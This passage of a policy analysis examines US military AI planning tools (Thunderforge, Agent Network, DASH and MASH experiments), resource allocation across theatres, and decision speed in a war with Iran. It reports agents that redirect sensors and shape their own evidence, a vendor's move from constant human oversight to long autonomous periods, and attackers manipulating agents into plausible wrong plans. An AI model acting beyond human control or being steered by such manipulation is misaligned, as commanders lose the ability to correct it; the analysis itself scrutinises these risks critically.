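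By January 2026 testing was under way at both commands, according to Scale AI. The company had also begun to connect Thunderforge to military simulators, starting with SAFE-SiM, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA developed to model missions from the seabed to space. Only specialists can operate most of these simulators, and a run can take days, so modelling is often the first step that staff drop in a crisis. With Thunderforge, a planner can request a run in ordinary language. Agents call the simulator, summarise the results and can start further runs with changed variables. Scale AI also describes "living" plans that would rewrite themselves as sensor data arrived, but acknowledges that Thunderforge cannot yet do this.

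Evidence on performance since then is thin. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying promotional material in October, reported that an unnamed research organisation had found planning teams 36% faster at mission analysis, an early stage of planning. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the same material, presented this as a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time". Gokmen (2026), in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the company's new Pentagon contract for data analysis and decision support was five times the size of the one it won in September 2025. The new contract is good evidence of demand, and perhaps of satisfied users, but it is not specific to Thunderforge.

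### Agent Network

Agent Network is meant to go beyond planning. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, said the project would develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The Pentagon launched the Agent Network project on 25 June 2026 with Pacific, Southern and European Commands, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Officials wanted a common network of agents so that individual units would not have to build their own. The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan the department's intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options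 for commanders "within seconds". The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on agent-coordination software from Lumbra, a smaller company.

If an intelligence report mentioned that a warship had left port, an agent could match the report with records of nearby aircraft and ships and offer three options: sending a patrol aircraft, asking an ally to look, or waiting for the next satellite pass. The "seconds" would cover only the step from the report to the options, not the time it took for the report to arrive, for an analyst to check that it named the right ship, or for the commander to think. Options produced this quickly can draw only on data already in the systems, so they miss anything that units keep in their own spreadsheets.

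The announcement promises testing but includes no measurements. It says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This rules out a system that picks a target and fires without anyone's approval, but agents could still do a great deal of sorting before a person looks. If they scan 10,000 objects and present five, the commander decides among those five. MeriTalk reports that "predictive targeting" is one of the first uses. Its article also describes people in "supervisory roles", which would give them less control than making every decision themselves.

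Agent Network is unusual in having commands from three theatres as partners from the start. Officials have described what it will offer each commander, but have not said whether it will compare the three commands' needs.

### From advice to action by degrees

An agent can advise on one task and act on its own in another, so classifying each output by what happens if nobody responds makes more sense than classifying the whole system.

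Transportation Command used AI in an advisory role during the war with Iran. Specialists on its operations floor built about 33 AI tools inside Maven in two weeks, and about half remain in use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which summarises an interview by DefenseScoop. One tool summarises State Department cables about access to bases and airspace, and another summarises the past 24 hours for the commander, but neither directs aircraft movements.

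| What the software does | Example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Transportation Command's 24-hour summary | Nothing happens |
| Recommends | A draft course of action from Thunderforge | Nothing happens |
| Starts other software | Further simulation runs with changed variables | Computers keep working, but no forces move |
| Redirects sensors | A drone turns to look at something unusual | The drone moves and may stop watching something else |
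| Prepares orders | A complete order that needs only a signature | The order waits, unless a rule releases it |
| Uses force | An autonomous weapon that a person has activated | The weapon can still fire |

Software begins to affect the world outside the headquarters when it redirects sensors. Scale AI is developing alerting agents for this purpose. If a ground sensor detects a disturbance, one agent passes the location to another, which points a camera or an overhead drone at it. There is a strong case for allowing this, because a missile warning may leave no time for a formal request and someone can always turn the camera back. But an agent that moves sensors also influences the evidence for its next recommendation, because it collects more data where it already suspects something and less elsewhere. If the sensor is a satellite that serves two theatres, the agent may also settle a minor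 conflict between their commanders' needs without either of them knowing.

A prepared order is still legally only advice, but having it already written makes it easier to approve. An officer given a finished draft may change only what looks wrong, rather than think about every line as they would when writing the order. Scale AI itself warns that an attacker who manipulated AI agents could make them misallocate forces or produce plausible but wrong plans, which people under time pressure would then approve. The company recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and putting barriers in front of consequential actions.

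Scale AI's position on human control has also changed. When it announced Thunderforge in 2025, it promised that its agents would work "always under human oversight". Its 2026 paper argues that requiring humans to approve every action (keeping them "in the loop") causes delays, and that commanders should instead be "on the loop", overseeing the system and stepping in at crucial points. It adds that some systems may need full autonomy for long periods, for example when an enemy is jamming communications. This is consistent with the earlier promise only if "oversight" can include periods when nobody can intervene.

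The planned Autonomous Warfare Command belongs near the bottom of the table because its machines move and may use force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November confirms the Pentagon has approved the command's mission. The command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with the armed forces and industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the officials who signed the memo wrote that the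 secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

The mission mostly concerns building and supplying drones, so it does not define how much they may do without approval. "Unmanned" is also broader than "autonomous", since a person may be steering a drone remotely. For the other commands, the most immediate effect might be a new headquarters that helps decide where drones go.

### Where machine-made plans fail

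Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some AI-generated plans were not viable in DASH, a 2025 experiment in which software teams had two weeks to build planning aids. A general who discussed the results said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, and was confident that later versions would make fewer errors. That is a reasonable answer to obvious mistakes, but subtle ones take more expertise to catch, and the hardest to see may be in the simulation used to test the plans.

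A plan's success in simulation can depend as much on the simulated enemy as on the plan itself. COA-GPT's opponents only defended fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, and Goecks and Waytowich wanted to remove that limit in later work. Huang and colleagues tested plans drafted by one language model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, against three different opponents in the same scenario. The plans succeeded in 67% of runs when another language model controlled the enemy, in about 7% against a simpler opponent, and in 4% against an opponent built for the study. The 67% may rest on very few runs, because all the reported results for that opponent are whole multiples of one third. A staff that had tested the plans only against the language model would have trusted plans that nearly always failed against the other two opponents.

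Simulations can also contain software faults. Vidra and colleagues found that their benchmark stored a setting meant to change how a scenario was framed but never used it. A test of whether framing mattered therefore showed a difference of exactly zero. With the same fault in a headquarters' software, a planner might tick a box for "ally refuses access to its bases" and conclude from the unchanged result that the plan could survive the refusal.

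Scale AI answers that Thunderforge uses validated, physics-based simulators and can run thousands of variations, while a human staff manages a handful of wargames. This is a real advantage for calculating fuel, distance and missile range, but more runs reduce only random error. If every run assumes that the enemy will defend a port it plans to abandon, adding runs won't correct the mistake. Physics also can't predict whether a government will fight or negotiate.

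A set of options may look more varied than it is. Five plans for reinforcing the Middle East could use different aircraft, routes and timings but all depend on bases in Spain, so all five would fail if Spain blocked access. Spain did block access early in the war with Iran, and Transportation Command then used AI agents to assess airfields, according to a magazine report that The Vanguard USA cites. A program that measures variety by comparing the actions in each plan would not detect this shared dependence, because the plans differ in nearly everything else.

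*US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes a planning meeting in November 2025 attended by more than 70 leaders. Four teams worked with three AI tools, changing tools after the first day, and each team started from a different premise. One assumed that Space Command was supporting another command, and another that the rest of the force was supporting Space Command. The other two planned for work with allies and for joint operations with cyber and special forces. Staff checked everything the tools produced, an approach one official called "AI generated, human curated". The team that assumed Space Command was being supported produced the most options. It is unknown whether those options were better, but choosing the premises in advance at least makes them explicit.

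Plans for one theatre can also ignore another. Park and colleagues keep simulated units inside their assigned areas and leave out strategy because it involves politics and diplomacy. That makes sense for a battalion attacking a hill, but two theatre commands may be counting on the same forces. The Planner that Huang and colleagues built accepts a plan P if the resources it uses, G(P), stay within a limit K. Suppose two commands apply this rule separately to a shared fleet of 50 refuelling aircraft. The Pacific plan needs 40 and the European plan needs 30, so both pass:

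40 ≤ 50 and 30 ≤ 50, but 40 + 30 = 70 > 50.

Neither staff could find an error in its own plan. Software with access to both plans could add up their demands and report a shortfall of 20 aircraft, but the secretary would still have to decide which plan to change.

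## How AI helps divide scarce forces among theatres

The example of 50 refuelling aircraft was invented, but commands do compete for tankers, and the war with Iran made that competition public. On 12 March 2026, less than two weeks after the war began, the generals who run European Command and Transportation Command answered questions about the competition from the Senate Armed Services Committee (*To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States European Command*, 2026).

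General Randall Reed of Transportation Command told the senators that more than 85% of American forces are in the United States. Reinforcing any theatre therefore tends to start with the same transport aircraft and the tankers that refuel planes crossing an ocean. Reed's command had surged to support Central Command, with help from European Command's tankers. When a senator asked whether the war had forced it to cancel or scale back exercises in the Pacific, Reed did not answer yes or no. He said access to the National Guard and Reserve helped preserve support for other commands, and promised to tell the committee if that support fell short.

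General Alexus Grynkewich of European Command confirmed that air defences had moved towards the Middle East. He had used some of his own air defences to protect NATO allies in the eastern Mediterranean, but said nobody had asked him to send missile defences out of Europe. One senator cited press reports that Patriot and THAAD missile-defence systems had left the Pacific for the Middle East, but neither general confirmed the reports.

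The war also took three aircraft carriers and their escorts, essentially all that the Navy could deploy, according to Montgomery's *Simultaneity*, an essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute. Transportation Command had assured access to ten commercial fuel tankers, but projectiles set one on fire in Bahrain on 2 March, leaving nine to share among all theatres.

Some of these shortages last much longer than others. Industry may need years to replace a large number of fired interceptors, while a refuelling aircraft can be used again but can serve only one theatre at a time. What runs short also depends on which wars coincide, as Montgomery shows by comparing three pairs of wars.

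| Wars at the same time | What they would compete for |
|---|---|
| China and Russia | Warships and strike aircraft, needed in opposite hemispheres |
| China and Iran | Carriers, destroyers, fighters, bombers, Army air defences, precision munitions and command systems |
| China and North Korea | Missile interceptors, ground forces and aircraft to control the skies |

### The argument over two major wars

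Montgomery reads the 2026 National Defense Strategy as an admission that the United States cannot realistically plan to fight two major wars at once. The strategy puts deterring China first and accepts more risk in Europe and the Middle East. Supporters of planning for one war argue that a larger force would cost too much and take too long to build, and that trying to cover every theatre would leave too little for the most dangerous rival. Their argument has some historical support. In the 1960s the Pentagon planned for a war in Europe, another in Asia and a small conflict in the Western Hemisphere. The plan proved unaffordable, especially once the United States had to pay for the Vietnam War, and it stopped influencing what the armed forces bought.

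In a 2025 chapter for the Washington think tank AEI, Dustin Walker argued against building forces for only one war. In his view, nobody can reliably predict where the next war will start or how long it will last. A president with enough forces for one war would be gambling whenever he or she used them, because little would be left for anywhere else. Forces built for a second theatre could also serve as a reserve if planners had underestimated the first war.

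Walker considers three substitutes for a larger force and rejects them all. Nuclear threats would not convince nuclear-armed rivals that the United States would risk so much over a conventional attack on an ally. Wartime mobilisation could at best replace losses. Allies should do more, but their new forces will take years to arrive. Grynkewich likewise told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Europeans would make great progress by 2030 but would not be ready to lead their own conventional defence until about 2035.

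The two sides are closer than the phrase "two-war military" suggests. Walker wants enough forces for a major war with China, an American-led but mostly European defence against Russia, and limited operations in the Middle East, rather than for two equal wars. Montgomery, who also wants more ships and munitions, argues that deterrence does not require the ability to win two major wars at once, because a second rival only has to believe that attacking during the first war would do it too much harm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much risk to accept in the second theatre. The war with Iran strengthens the case that theatres can need the same forces at once. It was much smaller than a war with China would be, yet it took carriers and munitions that the Pacific also needed. It does not show whether the United States can afford the larger force.

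Ships and aircraft take years or decades to build, so a commander in a war has to divide what already exists. According to AEI's chapter, the Pentagon's integrated plans coordinate several commands' response to a single conflict, but the department generally leaves simultaneous conflicts to crisis planning, which staff do quickly once events have begun. Two sound plans may therefore depend on the same forces, and nobody may have decided in advance which should have priority.

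### One stock, several theatres

Mathematicians would call this a constrained optimisation problem. Let S be the stock of some weapon, xᵢ the number sent to theatre i, fᵢ(xᵢ) the good that number does there, and wᵢ how much the theatre counts. The task is to

maximise w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ)

subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ S, with no x below zero.

The second line is what a planning tool for one theatre leaves out.

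Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A country has 100 interceptors and two theatres, and the benefit in each is

w(1 − exp(−x/50)),

where w is the chance of an attack multiplied by the value at stake. The formula builds in diminishing returns. The first 50 interceptors in a theatre protect about 63% of the value at stake there, and the next 50 add only another 23%. The best split is the one at which moving one more interceptor no longer helps, because the last one does equal good in both places:

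(w₁/50) exp(−x₁/50) = (w₂/50) exp(−x₂/50).

Rearranging gives

x₁ − x₂ = 50 ln(w₁/w₂).

With equal weights, each theatre gets 50. If the first theatre's weight is twice the second's, the difference between their shares is 50 × ln 2, or about 35, so the split is roughly 67 and 33. At a ratio of four, the split is 85 and 15, and above about 7.4, the first theatre gets everything.

Now suppose that the two theatres have the same value at stake and that everyone puts the chance of an attack in the second at 10%. For the first, some analysts say 10% and others 20%, and intelligence may not be able to resolve this kind of disagreement. Using 20% instead of 10% moves 17 interceptors from the second theatre to the first.

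The total benefit changes much less than the split does. If 20% is correct but the staff assumed 10% and divided the stock equally, the total is only about 3% below the best possible, and many other splits give almost the same total. But the second theatre's protection falls from 63% of the value at stake to 48% if it gets 33 interceptors instead of 50. Software that prints "67 and 33" gives a false impression of precision. It would be more useful to show every split within a few percent of the best and what each would mean for each theatre.

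A commander can also keep some interceptors in reserve. Suppose exactly one of the two theatres will be attacked, both are equally likely to be the target, and the stakes are the same in each. Sending 50 interceptors to each theatre protects 63% of the one attacked. If each theatre gets 40 and the country holds back 20, the attacked theatre ends up with 60 and protects 70% if the reserve arrives in time, but only 55% if it doesn't. Holding the reserve is worthwhile only if the chance that it arrives in time is above about 55%. Estimating that chance is a transport problem, which suits software better than estimating whether a rival will attack. If both theatres are attacked, only one can have the reserve.

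### Sound requests that add up to too much

The clash over refuelling aircraft can also happen with interceptors. If each headquarters aims to protect at least 80% of the value at stake, its software correctly calculates that this takes 81 interceptors, and the two headquarters together request 162 from a stock of 100.

A common cut-off would solve this. If both commands were only told to ask for less, neither would know how much less. With equal weights, each tool would request 50 interceptors if both stopped adding to their requests once another interceptor would add less than about 0.74% of the value at stake. Economists call this cut-off a shadow price, the value of one more unit of a scarce stock. Someone with a view of the whole stock has to calculate it, and it changes whenever the stock or a theatre's needs change.

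The method also gives commands a reason to exaggerate. If a headquarters doubled its estimate of the threat, it would get 67 interceptors instead of 50, once the cut-off had risen to fit the stock. Even without meaning to exaggerate, officers who study one rival every day may rate it as more dangerous than outsiders would, and their software learns from their reports.

Even within one theatre, plans from different tools can rely on the same supplies. Marines in the Pacific are testing a logistics decision tool to automate the gathering of supply data, according to Defense One (2026). US Army Pacific has helped validate a separate University of Arkansas model, which Fugate (2026), in *Project Spotlight*, describes as a working prototype. Disaster relief and preparation for large-scale combat share one central supply chain there, and the model shows planners how supporting one reduces what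 is available for the other. This is a better use of an optimiser than having it choose between them. But if the Marines' tool and the Army's model counted the same fuel as available, each could produce a convincing plan that used it.

China has a more centralised arrangement. Homeland Security Newswire's *China's Military AI Logistics* describes a Joint Logistic Support Force, founded in 2016, that gathers data from military units, bases and civilian contractors to plan supply across theatres. Its AI tools are meant to forecast demand, choose routes and allocate supplies. A single logistics headquarters should more easily notice when two theatres have claimed the same trucks. But every theatre would suffer if the headquarters had wrong data or an enemy cut its links. Chinese forces have tried parts of the system in exercises but have not used it to supply a major war.

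### Why the weights are a political choice

The weights raise the same problem as those in Caine's risk algorithm, but here w combines the chance of attack with the value at stake. The chance of attack is a forecast, which analysts can at least argue about with evidence, while the value at stake depends on national priorities.

At the March hearing, Senator Jack Reed said that the United States now had to send Patriot missiles to the Gulf instead of to Ukraine, and asked whether it should give Ukraine more help. Grynkewich answered that there were "always global trade offs" and that the level of support was ultimately "a policy question", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. He could advise on which weapons would help Ukraine most. But deciding how many Ukrainian power stations to leave exposed to protect an American base in the Gulf is a policy choice, and voters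 can hold a president responsible for it but not a software designer.

A published strategy doesn't supply the weights either. "China first" is a ranking, but the formula needs a ratio, and very different splits of the 100 interceptors fit that ranking. If the Pacific's weight is 1.1 times the Middle East's, the best split is 52 for the Pacific and 48 for the Middle East. If it is eight times as large, the Pacific gets all 100.

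The choice of time period can change the result just as much. Suppose leaders consider a defeat in the Pacific five times as bad as one in the Middle East. The chance of war this year is 100% in the Middle East, where fighting has already started, and 10% in the Pacific. The weights are 1 × 1 = 1 for the Middle East and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the Pacific. The Middle East should therefore get 67 of the 100 interceptors, even though leaders give the Pacific higher priority.

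But an interceptor fired this year may take three years to replace. If the Pacific risk stays at 10% in each of those years, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The Pacific's weight rises to about 1.36, and it should now get 58 interceptors while the Middle East gets 42. The split changes only because the planner has looked further ahead, using the same values and forecasts. A programmer might have set that time horizon as a default without realising that it decides which theatre comes first. The calculation also treats the chance of attack as fixed, although a rival may react when forces leave.

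These are reasons to keep the weights where leaders can see and change them. The choice of ratio is political even if it is hidden inside the software. A secretary who can change the ratio with a slider and see how the recommended allocation of interceptors changes at least knows what the recommendation depends on.

### Transportation Command's tools in the war with Iran

The best-documented use of AI for moving forces during the war was at Transportation Command, and it concerned facts about transport rather than weights. Before the war, the command's data scientists and engineers worked in a different building from its operators and might receive a problem by email. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that when the war began, leaders put these specialists on the floor of the global operations centre for the first time,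 where screens showed how forces were moving and where Iran was striking back. Operators brought them problems, and the specialists had 24 hours to build a first working solution, which they then improved with feedback.

Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said this arrangement produced the roughly 33 apps in two weeks. Some were dashboards, and other combatant commands could use some of the apps. The command's political adviser, who had been facing hundreds of pages of State Department cables, got the tool that summarises them.

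General Reed asked for the 24-hour summary each morning. It took about 15 seconds to produce and included the number of late movements. Samuelson said four or five people used to spend hours preparing it.

All of these figures come from Samuelson, who directed the work, and none comes with a count of errors. The saving is still easy to believe, because counting late flights is routine once the data is in one place, and staff can check the answer against the flight records. The cable tool is harder to check, because a summary that misses a line about closed airspace can still look complete. Building 33 apps in two weeks also left little time for testing. That risk is reasonable for a morning briefing, but less so for a tool used to decide which command's cargo waits.

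General Reed said in April, in DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify*, that Central Command was getting help from Pacific Command, mainly with fuel, and from European Command. Transportation Command rerouted aircraft through other airfields and spread its fuel over more sites. Reed said that information technology and some "smart" systems helped the commands reach a common understanding of events and develop options faster. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon had also set up two-way sharing of important logistics and personnel data during the war.

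This is evidence that AI-supported logistics worked across theatres in wartime. However, it covers one war, supplied with help from other commands, and does not show what those commands gave up to provide that help. A worldwide figure for late movements could look good while one theatre's cargo sat on the runway. A national leader would learn much more from a breakdown by command, with the reason for each delay.

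### The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool

Pacific Command's Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is meant to go further and recommend what to do about shortages. (Sustainment is the military term for keeping forces supplied.) *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Pacific Command, Northern Command, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit launched the project in August 2025. In February 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit announced prototype contracts for Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs. Their software is meant to forecast what forces will need weeks in advance, compare courses of action and let planners ask "what if" questions.

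The Pentagon's requirements cover much of what theatres compete for. They include munitions, bulk fuel, refuelling aircraft, spare parts and the evacuation of casualties, according to ExecutiveGov. The Pentagon also asked for agents whose output fits the decision-maker's objectives, and for algorithms that experts can verify mathematically. Verification can establish that a program found the best answer for the weights it was given, but not that those weights were right.

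Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026), an article sponsored by Zebra Technologies, describes the trials, which involve Pacific Command, Northern Command, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Army's command for Europe and Africa. The first contract period runs until at least March 2027. Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey, a logistics planner at Northern Command, said that a deployment plan can have thousands of rows of data, in which people struggle to spot that two movements will collide. The tool can flag where this will happen and recommend a fix in time to act. It can also look for points where several supply chains meet, such as a port that would hold up food, fuel and ammunition together if it were damaged.

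Toomey said that AI could assess the effects of a disruption and recommend solutions in seconds, while a group with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. He was describing a "sandbox" for hypothetical scenarios that Northern Command still wants to build, so his comparison is closer to an expectation than a test result. He also thinks the tool can reduce bias, because officers who have worked hard on a plan want it to win. His point about attachment is fair, but the software's weights can still favour one theatre, and planners may question the tool less if they think it is objective.

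The innovation unit wants to cut the time that logisticians spend managing "conflicting logistics priorities". If the finished tool holds several commands' requests together, it could flag the 62 excess interceptors before anyone promised them. The trial partners come from several parts of the world, which is encouraging, but it is unclear from official descriptions whether the tool will compare their needs or serve each command separately.

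### Counting munitions

Even a good allocation tool needs an accurate figure for S, the size of the stock, and the war showed how hard that is to get. Stanley called for a better view of munitions as Maven was expanding into supply chains, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov. The need was urgent because munitions were being used so quickly. Stanley said American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At the conference Harper covered, he said the Pentagon had underestimated the length of past wars and now needed data reaching back through procurement to suppliers to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days.

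Officials and outside analysts disagreed publicly about how many munitions were left. In early March, Caine announced a shift from long-range missiles to shorter-range weapons such as guided bombs. Airforce Technology's *US substitutes ‘stand-off’ for ‘stand-in’ munitions against Iran* quotes Hegseth as saying that the campaign no longer needed the more advanced missiles and that stocks of them, and of Patriot interceptors, were "extremely strong". Mark Cancian of CSIS said industry had not kept up with the use of certain munitions, including Patriots, although Patriot production had about doubled since 2022.

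Either the weakness of Iran's air defences or a wish to save missiles could explain the shift. Montgomery points to firmer evidence of scarcity: the acting Navy secretary confirmed that agreed arms deliveries to Taiwan were late because American forces needed the munitions for Iran. The United States therefore probably did not have a comfortable surplus of every type of munition.

A wrong count of the stock causes harm after the theatres have made their plans. In the earlier example of two theatres with equal weights, suppose the records show 100 interceptors but there are really 80. The first theatre receives the 50 it planned for, but the second receives only 30 and can protect 45% of the value at stake instead of 63%. If the staff had known the true figure, each theatre would have received 40 and planned for that number.

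The inventory would have to record not just a total but each weapon's type, location and condition, and whether another command already plans to use it. A Tomahawk, which strikes targets on land, cannot replace an interceptor, and a missile that needs repair or is on the wrong continent may be useless for weeks.

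## What AI does to decision time

AI mainly shortens the staff work that produces options, not the time a commander takes to judge them. For example, software can count the interceptors in a depot within seconds, but a person still has to decide which theatre gets them.

Suppose a headquarters needs ten hours to respond to an event: eight for staff work and two for the commander to question the staff, weigh the options and choose. If software makes the staff work 100 times faster, the eight hours shrink to about five minutes, but the whole response still takes 2.08 hours. The response is only 4.8 times as fast, and human judgement now takes up 96% of it. Even instant staff work would make the response only five times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

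The gain is smaller still when theatres share forces. Suppose the chosen option needs another command's aircraft, and consulting everyone and getting the defence secretary's signature takes another six hours. Making staff work 100 times faster would then only roughly halve the total, from 16 hours to 8.08.

Judgement may not stay at two hours either. A commander who spends two hours on three options gives each one 40 minutes. At the same rate, ten options would take six hours and 40 minutes, which uses up more than half the time the software saved. Officers also learn about a problem by working on it, so a staff that did not build the plan may be less able to answer the commander's questions about it.

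### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more about the speed of these tools than most organisations, through its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Programmers from the Air Force and several companies work in Las Vegas alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. Each sprint in 2025 focused on one step of that work.

In April 2025, an Air Force DASH sprint tested software that helps battle managers decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as attacking a target or resupplying a unit. Battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with the software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time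 fell to a seventh of what it was without the software. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the battle managers always did the unassisted round first.

In DASH 2, the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer spending 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to review them all. The tools were again about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Even at 90%, 600 of 6,000 recommendations would be invalid. Air & Space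 Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes one such error, in which the software proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather.

Officials have given very different speed-ups for this experiment. Breaking Defense reported that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. By those figures, the software was about 120 times faster at producing a set of options and 400 times faster per option. But *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, spoke of recommendations that came 16 times faster. No public account explains the difference. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the final round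 compared people working alone with people using the software, so the result would depend heavily on whether timing stopped when the options appeared or when somebody had chosen one.

In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven software teams on full courses of action, including routes, refuelling and supporting forces. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and was up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

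The organisers deliberately made the task hard for the human participants. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports Ohlund's caveats. Most participants knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved other domains, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which they tended to forget or misremember under pressure. They also had to use unclassified approximations instead of the real performance data they knew from their jobs. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how well an experienced staff plans with familiar data.

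The software, by contrast, had help from the company behind the 97%, which had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its tool could use them. The time of under a minute appears to exclude this preparation, which in a war would add to decision time whenever unfamiliar data arrived.

It is also unclear how the evaluators judged viability. The public accounts do not say who scored the plans, how many they scored or whether they knew which ones came from software. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains the measure as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, so a viable plan could still be unwise. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing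 an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. One participant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that still needed work.

### The 2026 experiments with the Space Force

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of these steps in a two-week experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. The tools came from different companies and exchanged data through software from the Air Force's research laboratory. Space Force members took part as operators for the first time.

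The clearest result comes from one air battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). With the software, Sochia's team completed five or six taskings in about the time it had needed for one a week earlier, which was 50 minutes to an hour. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way and described only "initial trends".

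Sochia's five- or sixfold gain is close to the sevenfold gain in the first DASH. Both figures include people's own work with the software, and both are far below the 120- or 400-fold gains from the software alone. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but the ten-hour example shows why such a gap is likely.

MASH also showed that the extra options can go to other commanders for a decision. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a commander who has it. A team that finishes six taskings an hour instead of one may therefore send those commanders six requests.

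Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes another DASH, held in July, in which a member of the Space Force led the crew and the rules for using force changed during the scenario. It quotes the research laboratory's Elizabeth Frost as saying that a well-designed combination of people and software can free up an operator's mental resources, but it gives no figures for speed or workload. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which people have to weigh trade-offs. Such problems would test judgement much better than counting valid plans does.

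No published account describes a DASH or MASH scenario with several theatres. The scenarios combined air, sea, space and cyber operations, but a single battle can involve all of these. The Global Information Dominance Experiments brought several commands together, but their organisers have not published comparable timings.

### The pace of the war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, but they did not keep up that rate. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports Central Command's count after two days, which suggests that the second day was much slower. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) put the total at about 6,000, an average of 460 a day. The total had passed 13,000 by the ceasefire in April, after 38 days, so the average for the last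 25 days was about 280 a day.

The number of strikes in a day does not measure how many decisions were made that day. In the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, Caine said that the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. The president's final order reached Central Command more than nine hours before the attack began. Staff had probably chosen most of the first day's targets well before then, with time to check them.

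Targets that appeared during the fighting are a better measure of decisions under pressure. The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) reports Caine's statement that about 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they appeared once aircraft were already in the air. That is an average of about four an hour, day and night. But in a briefing reproduced by Iran Watch, Hegseth spoke of 200 dynamic strikes in a single night. If that night's operations lasted ten hours, the strikes averaged one every three minutes.

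The total of 13,000 covers only Operation Epic Fury, which ended with the April ceasefire. CENTCOM (2026) reported strikes on 12 consecutive nights in July, and smaller ones continued into November, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026). Several other commands supported Epic Fury, including Space, Cyber and European Commands, but its targets were in one theatre, so it did not test whether the same people could approve strikes at this pace in two.

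Stanley gave Congress two descriptions of AI's contribution to this pace that seem to conflict. One was that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and the other was that the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". Both can be true if they refer to different steps. Stanley did not define either step, but synchronising usually means getting headquarters and units to agree on who strikes what, when and with which weapon. A strike that needs this agreement still takes hours to arrange, even if the software finds the target in seconds.

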